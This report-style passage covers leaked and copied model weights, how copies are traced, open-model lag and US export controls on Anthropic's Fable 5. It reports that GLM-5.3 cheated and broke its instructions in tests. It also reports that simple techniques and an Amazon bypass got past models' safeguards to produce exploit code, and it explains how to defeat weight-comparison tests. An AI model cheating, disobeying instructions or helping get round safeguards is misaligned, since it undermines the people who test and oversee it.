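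An anonymous account uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face in late January 2024 under the name Miqu. It had 70 billion parameters and came only in quantised form. Users noticed its answers resembled those of a model Mistral then offered only as a hosted service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said publicly that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, and said the leaked copy carried a watermark.

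Mensch left a comment on the file's page suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove it. Other users converted the weights back to a 16-bit format. This made the model easier to train but did not restore the lost precision. They then merged it with other models. By then, Meta's original weights had passed through Mistral, a customer, an anonymous account and a group of hobbyists.

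In both cases, the developer was vulnerable because it had given copies to outsiders. A watermark can at least help a company identify which customer leaked its model, and perhaps deter others from doing the same.

### Finding out where a model came from

The family trees and derivative counts rely on uploaders naming the parent model. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave that label blank, so the data omit the people who would most interest an investigator. Model descriptions are not much help either, because Laufer and colleagues found that the labels on two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's.

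If someone has only renamed a file, a checksum will identify it with almost no risk of error. But changing one weight even slightly defeats the check, and investigators then have to look for similarity instead of an exact match.

#### Comparing weights

Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights remain largely unrelated even if they learn similar skills. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually moves the weights only a short way from where they were. An investigator with both files can list corresponding weights a and b and calculate their cosine similarity:

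similarity = Σ(a × b) / ( √Σa² × √Σb² )

A result of 1 means the two lists are the same apart from scale, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of a million random weights centred on zero, the similarity is typically about 0.001 above or below zero. If fine-tuning changes the weights in random directions by 10 per cent of their overall size, the similarity is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so an ordinary fine-tuned copy is easy to recognise.

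Someone who expects this test can evade it by renumbering the units within a layer and moving their connections to match. The network still gives the same answers, but a weight-by-weight comparison finds almost nothing in common. An investigator can try to work out the new order and undo it, but this is harder if the person has also removed layers or trained the model for a long time afterwards. The test's main limitation is that it needs both sets of weights, so it can't be used on a hosted product such as Composer.

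#### Comparing answers

For hosted models, investigators can send the same questions to the suspected copy and the original, then check whether their answers match more often than those of unrelated models. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, because any good model will say that Paris is the capital of France. Miqu's users informally made roughly this kind of comparison.

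This approach is prone to false alarms. Models trained on the same web pages share many habits, and a model distilled from another may imitate its style closely without containing any of its weights. Matching answers alone can't show whether a model was copied or distilled, although the legal and commercial consequences may be very different. A company that wants to avoid detection can also change the style of its model's answers through the system prompt or further training.

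#### Planting a fingerprint

A developer can train a model to give a particular strange reply to a secret prompt, which serves as a fingerprint for identifying copies later. Using several fingerprints can make a false match extremely unlikely. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right reply to each of five such prompts, and the five were independent, it would have a 1 in 10^15 chance of matching them all. The developer can also check for fingerprints in a model offered through an ordinary hosted service, by sending it the prompts.

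Planted responses have to be trained into the model before its weights are released or leaked. The owner also has to keep the prompts secret, because anyone who learns them could train the same replies into a model that isn't a copy. Further fine-tuning or merging may weaken the response, and a host can block it by filtering out strange prompts. The method is also awkward for an open release, because a planted response is technically the same thing as the hidden triggers that made some Debian developers demand training data.

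#### Searching a whole repository

A test that works well for checking one suspected copy can produce too many errors when run on every model in a large repository. Suppose a repository holds 3 million models, of which 1,000 are unlabelled copies of a particular model. A test that catches 90 per cent of the copies would find 900. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unrelated models, it would flag about 3,000 of them, and more than three-quarters of all the flagged models would not be copies.

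These rates are only an example, but any test has the same problem when copies are rare. The repository could reasonably use such a test to choose files for closer inspection, but if it deleted models automatically based on the result, it would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

### Taking models down

Once a site's operators know which files to remove, they can remove them in minutes. It is harder to tell whether people can still get the files elsewhere.

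In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Many were adapters that users had trained on photographs of people, and could produce sexual images of them. Users had saved copies before the ban took effect, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face.

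Adapters are particularly easy to move. A collection of 5,000 adapters at 100 megabytes each would total 500 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. A large language model takes more storage, but a torrent made LLaMA easy to move too.

Removal can still reduce casual use. A person who has to find a torrent, judge whether the file is safe and install the model may give up, and most companies will not build on a model that a reputable site has banned. Removal can also disrupt some existing users, though not those who keep a local copy, because much software downloads a model from Hugging Face whenever it starts on a new machine.

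#### Hugging Face under Nvidia

Removing a model from a site should have a larger effect if nearly everyone gets models there. Hugging Face comes closest to that position. NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion, says Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, so a government that wanted to discourage the use of a few prominent models would need to request only a small number of removals.

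The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Hugging Face expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It gives a base price of about $11.9 billion, plus $1 billion in shares to retain staff. The additional $1 billion accounts for most of the difference between the published figures.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would change the owner's incentives more than the US government's legal reach, since Hugging Face is already based in the United States. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it gains when people have many models to choose from. Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and not to require Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has also warned that government limits on open or Chinese models would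 be a risk to its business. For now, it seems more likely to resist broad demands to remove models than to welcome them.

But Nvidia would have other reasons to interfere. It publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and would also control the main site where its competitors release theirs. It could favour some models in search results, or stop hosting one that embarrassed it with an important government. There is no evidence that it plans to do either, and doing so would damage its reputation, given the promise of openness.

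Even a cooperative site owner could remove only the copies on its own site. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to delete Qwen, the uploaders' labels would help it find most of the 151,448 declared derivatives, but unlabelled ones would be harder to identify. Companies would keep their private copies, and Alibaba would have little reason to follow an American order to delete Qwen from ModelScope, which it runs. People could also upload the models to Hugging Face again under new names.

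An order of that kind would probably do the most harm to users who had disclosed which model they used. A university that had correctly labelled its fine-tuned Qwen model would lose its page, while someone who had given the same model another name might keep theirs. If uploaders expected such orders, more of them would omit the parent model's name, and the records used to trace models would become less complete.

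## What a copy is worth after its developer moves on

A copied model stays as it was when copied, while its developer and rival companies keep releasing better ones. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

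Kimi K3 had lost relative value, which is a model's worth compared with the best model available, but it had kept its absolute value, which is the set of tasks it can do. A copy of the model that could write a working program in July can still write it in September or in 2030.

When people who hold the pipeline view argue that a copy soon becomes outdated, they mostly mean that it loses value relative to newer models. Those who hold the weights view care more about the copy's absolute value, because a model that can help someone cause a disaster can still do so after better models appear.

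### How far open models lag

Several groups have estimated how old a closed model is by the time an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

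The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Index scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If they had required it to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

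CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results under this rule:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI used this method to estimate a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro, which it found similar to GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

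The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

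| Measured by | Open model | Subject | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best on each day | General ability | Varies | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
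| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

#### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old, according to CAISI. On a software test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, although it beat Opus on a public mathematics test by 97 to 92. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek's charts were more favourable than the text of its technical paper, in which it conceded a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted by the Council on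 Foreign Relations.

Developers can train towards public tests, and the questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Its private results may overstate the lag, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a host that sets up a model badly lowers the model's score. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

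The lag also varies by subject. GLM-5.2 matched a February model at hacking but only a December model overall.

Even an accurate lag in months can obscure a large gap in ability if frontier models have just improved sharply. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI warns for the same reason that GLM-5.2's results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

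About six months seems a fair working figure for general ability, with a couple of months' uncertainty either way.

#### Kimi K3 and later models

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32 per cent on a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind the best American models, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

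Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated that open models generally lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September. It used data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year.

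Later evidence suggests the opposite. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a forecast that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models, though the new chip rules had barely taken effect. The same article gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, 47. That gap isn't comparable with the three points between the closed leader and the best open model in Mozilla's September data, because Artificial Analysis has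 since changed its tests.

All these figures describe the best open models running on whatever hardware they need. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone with modest equipment therefore lags by more than the headline figure. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

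### From months to index points

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, the holder of a copy can estimate how far behind it is:

deficit = gap on the day of copying + 14 × age in years

A thief who copies the best model starts with no gap, but the copy then falls behind by 14 points a year. It is about 4.7 points behind after four months and 28 points behind after two years. Someone who downloads an open-weight model starts about 8 points behind, so the gap is nearly 13 points after four months and 36 after two years.

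Real scores fit the formula quite well. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a score of 140.8, 9.2 points behind GPT-5, released the same week, which scored 150.0. The formula adds about 10 points over the next eight and a half months, for a predicted deficit of 19.2. The best model by then, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, so the actual deficit was 18.6.

A 28-point deficit is about the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 (126.0) and GPT-5.2 (153.7). Few companies that sell an AI product could compete using a model that far behind.

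By this conversion, four months also understates the open models' lag. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's 8-point gap equals nearly seven months, which is closer to the result under Epoch's stricter definition.

### Abilities that do not expire

Suppose, to simplify, that a harmful task needs a model with an index score of at least 145. A stolen model that scores 150 can do it on the first day. Two years later, the frontier has reached 178, 28 points above the copy, but the copy can still do the task because neither its score nor the threshold has changed.

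Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for Firefox before it ships the update to users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this without human help. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier.

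Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their main point.

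Some dangerous tasks remain out of reach for models that are only slightly weaker. In the exploit-writing test, the best American models gained the power to run any code they liked on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. But it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 of them will succeed at least once about 90 per cent of the time:

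1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

The simulated network had no defenders, and real defenders would probably notice some of the failures. Capable models can also be unreliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed in multistage attacks but violate its instructions in other tests.

#### When the threshold moves

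Defenders can sometimes make an attacker's task harder. Once people install the Firefox update, an exploit built from the fix it contains no longer works against them, and the attacker has to start again with the next fix. If Mozilla shipped updates sooner after publishing the code, GLM-5.3 would be less dangerous with the same weights. AISI therefore treats open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. That time helps much less in biology if defences take years, as Amodei fears.

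Users can also get more out of the same weights with better software, more computing power or further training. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them. The ability testers measure at release is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum.

#### Useful work

Harmless tasks have thresholds too. Once a company has a model that sorts invoices accurately, it gains little from a better one. Interconnects notes that a task becomes far cheaper once a permissively licensed open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. AISI's tests give an idea of the saving. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

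An old copy is only useful in this way if it was good enough to begin with. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the comparison suggests that a copy made in 2026 will stay useful for longer than one made in early 2025.

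### Starting a new pipeline from someone else's weights

The holder of a copy can train it further in three common ways, which differ greatly in cost.

Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict text, using new material such as recent documents or text in a language it handles badly. The computing needed is proportional to the number of tokens, so for the example model, which was trained on 67 trillion tokens, one trillion more would take 1.5 per cent of the original computing. The main difficulty is that a model can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Developers usually prevent this by mixing in some of the earlier training data, which an outsider normally doesn't have and must replace with something similar.

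The same formula gives the compute for fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-14B. About 4 billion more tokens can be enough to teach a model R1's style of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-14B on that many takes 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion, or about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.02 per cent of the compute used to train it originally.

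Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. Each token takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4.0 × 10^24 including V3's training, or about 21 per cent more.

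#### What further training has achieved

Epoch AI's index includes several models alongside the ones they started from.

| Starting model | Later model | Extra computing, as a share of the original | Index score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B, Meta | Stable Beluga 2, Stability AI | No estimate | 113.1 to 116.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 21% | 133.1 to 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% | 133.1 to 146.5 |
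| Kimi K2, Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% | 140.6 to 145.6 |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 140.6 to 148.2 |

Only Stability AI worked on another company's weights. Its version of Llama 2, released two days after Meta published the original, scored about 3 points higher. The margins of error overlap, so the true improvement may have been smaller. The measured gain closed about a quarter of the gap to GPT-4, the frontier model at the time, which scored 126.0.

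DeepSeek and Moonshot gained much more, but they had their own data, training code and staff. Ai2 also had a complete pipeline when it gave Olmo 3 extra training.

In early 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its R1 model. According to the benchmark site CodeSOTA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version scored 94.5 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored almost the same after the same training, even though its base model was unrelated and less than half the size. Both scored slightly below R1. The scores don't show how much DeepSeek's training added, because the base models already had some of the skill.

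Cursor went furthest with another developer's weights, using them as the starting point for Composer 2. But a company that can afford to train on that scale already has a substantial pipeline, and uses the copy to save time.

#### Where the gains stop

Reinforcement learning depends on the starting model sometimes succeeding. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 47 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, which would give the training something to reward. If the rate is once in 10,000, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A team can start with easier problems or show the model worked solutions, but someone has to produce those, and a stronger base model would need fewer of them.

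The science scores of the small models trained on R1's text suggest that broad knowledge is another limit. Four billion tokens can't replace the trillions that a larger model learned from.

DeepSeek's record suggests that these limits take a while to have much effect. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it raised the score of models built on V3 by about 13 points, nearly as fast as the frontier moved. Moonshot's K2 line gained 11 points in nine months. Both companies then trained larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about three times as much computing to train as V3, and DeepSeek probably would not have paid for that if it had expected the same result from more training on V3. An outsider trying to keep up would have needed a new base model at the same point, and would have had to train one or use one that someone else had published.

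Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 per cent to 55. If this is roughly right, someone who starts from a published base model saves only a small part of what the leaders spend on computing, and still has to pay for post-training, where they spend the most. A stolen copy of a finished model is worth more because it includes the results of post-training, but the thief would have to pay for the next round.

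### Updates and retirement

Customers of a hosted model don't have to do any of this work. The provider fixes faults, improves the safeguards and replaces the model with a better one.

The provider also decides which model a name refers to. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June version 121.8. The margins of error overlap, so OpenAI may not have made GPT-4 worse, but the two versions are different models. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed between its April and June 2025 versions, then rose 3 points in September.

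Providers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while before retiring it. Customers then have to test the successor and rewrite instructions that no longer work as intended. They also have to repeat any fine-tuning, because the provider keeps the tuned weights. Only the provider could bring the old model back, because it still has the file.

Users can keep using a downloaded model as long as they like. AISI counts this as a benefit of open weights, which give users "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". This matters particularly to researchers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it could repeat its tests years after Z.ai stops offering the model. It tested the American models through their providers' services, and won't be able to repeat those tests once the providers retire the models.

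The same permanence is a problem when a model turns out to be dangerous, because its developer can only recommend that people switch.

A downloaded model has no information about events after its training data ends, unless users supply recent documents. Nobody is obliged to fix its faults. It also costs money to run, and hosting companies have little reason to keep serving a model that few customers want, so the last users of a very large one may have to rent a pair of servers for their own use.

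### Who is affected by ageing

A model's ageing matters most to people who use it to compete. A company that sells a coding assistant loses customers to rivals with better models, so a stolen or downloaded copy would keep it competitive for a few months at most. The same is true of a government that wants a military or scientific lead over another. Both need a development pipeline, or a supplier who has one and will keep sharing the models it produces.

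The developer's move to newer models matters much less to a hospital that uses its copy to summarise letters, or a firm that uses one to translate manuals, provided the copy does the job well enough. They may eventually replace it because a newer model is cheaper to run.

An old copy's value to criminals depends on the victim. A two-year-old model may be of little use against a bank that defends itself with current ones, but small organisations often run old software for years, and an old copy could keep working against them for as long as they leave known flaws unfixed. The danger that a copy will help someone build a biological weapon depends on whether it can provide the help that person lacks, and the release of a stronger model elsewhere does not reduce that danger.

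After a year, the weights of a closed developer's model have little commercial value, but a thief could still use whatever dangerous abilities the model has. How long the developer should guard the weights depends partly on whether open-weight models have the same abilities. If such a model appears after about six months, a criminal then gains little by stealing the older weights instead of downloading the open ones for free. If no open model has caught up in some dangerous subject, the developer has reason to protect the weights long after retiring the model.

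## United States export controls: from model files to hosted access

The US government's main legal tool for keeping model weights from foreigners is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools and chips, as well as software and know-how. In January 2025 BIS extended them to certain weights files. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to decide who could use a model, even though the weights stayed on the provider's machines.

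### How something intangible becomes an export

The EAR apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Drawings of a chip-etching machine, for example, are technology.

Sending technology out of the country is an export, whether by ship or by email. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on deemed exports, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Texas company shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. The company can freely show the same drawings to US citizens and permanent residents, because they are not foreign persons.

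Most exports need no licence. Whether one does depends on the item's entry in the control list, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. BIS can also privately notify a company that certain transactions now need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. These letters normally concern particular customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials have sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often ahead of a public rule.

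### Why published weights fall outside

The EAR do not apply to published technology and software, so no list entry or letter under the EAR can require a licence for them. Under section 734.7, material counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website.

Open weights fit this description. After OpenAI put gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, an American company could send the same file to a customer in Shanghai without a licence for the file. OpenAI did not need a licence to upload it either, because posting something on a public site is one way to publish it.

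Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, so its weights probably did not yet count as published under the EAR. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result to itself, the EAR can apply to the new, unpublished file even though the original is exempt.

BIS could narrow the exclusion by rewriting its own regulations, and it has a precedent. Since 2020, the EAR have covered certain files for 3D-printing guns even when somebody posts them online. A similar exception for weights would let BIS require a licence before a developer uploads a model. It would not affect copies people already have, and developers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

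### Item 4E091

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the export control list. In the rule's abstract, BIS described the entry as a control on weights "for certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It applied to models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

Training the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which was among the strongest open-weight models at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about 2.6 times that amount.

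The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would in effect rise as open models improved. Requiring a license to export a model's weights makes little sense when anyone can download an equally good model.

Training compute was a rough way to apply that idea, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed only about eight months behind the frontier, was trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The control would not have covered a closed American model trained with that little compute.

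BIS tried to close two ways of avoiding its controls on model weights. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that the bureau wrote a "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Such rules extend American jurisdiction to things that companies make abroad with American technology, in this case advanced chips. BIS also told American cloud companies to be wary if the US subsidiary of a foreign company asked them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights. Otherwise, a foreign developer could use its subsidiary to rent computers in the United States, train a model on them, and take the weights abroad.

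These controls all applied to the model file. A customer in a restricted country could still send prompts to a model in the United States, because doing so did not move the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule controlled model weights but did not specify whether a model itself counts as technology.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, so it was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, BIS began to rescind it and told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The formal repeal, which removed 4E091, took effect 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's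 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The entry was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials did not rely on it. They had already disavowed it, and a control on weights would not have applied to ordinary customers.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 orders

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

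The report reached the government. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, "including deemed export", to any destination or any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

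The order covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian working in Ohio, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address or payment card may suggest where a person is, but not their nationality, and thousands of people can use one business account. Anthropic therefore switched off both models that night for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

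#### How dangerous was the flaw?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could still get from a Chinese model, because a letter to an American company would not affect access to that model.

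#### Two letters and a new filter

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in daily talks. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted.

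Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. That order is understandable because officials could list the few organisations that used Mythos, but not the members of the public who used Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls in the 12 June letter (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, less than three weeks after the shutdown.

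Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to share information about serious bypasses.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the first letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

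### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control on a hosted model might cover: the weights, the use of the model, and dangerous answers. The table adds published weights for comparison.

| What the control covers | Who would need permission | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Anyone sending the file abroad; foreign staff who work with it | Ordinary customers never receive the file |
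| Use of a hosted model | Every foreign user | Use may not be an export |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who would receive them | The provider has to recognise them |
| Published weights | Nobody, under the present rules | BIS would have to change the exclusion, and copies are already abroad |

Lutnick's letter covered use, where the legal basis for control is weakest. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review compares this with a 2016 rule in which BIS explained what "release" means. Technology has to be revealed to a person to count as released, so briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily enough. On that reading, a Canadian in Ohio who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet has not received the technology behind it.

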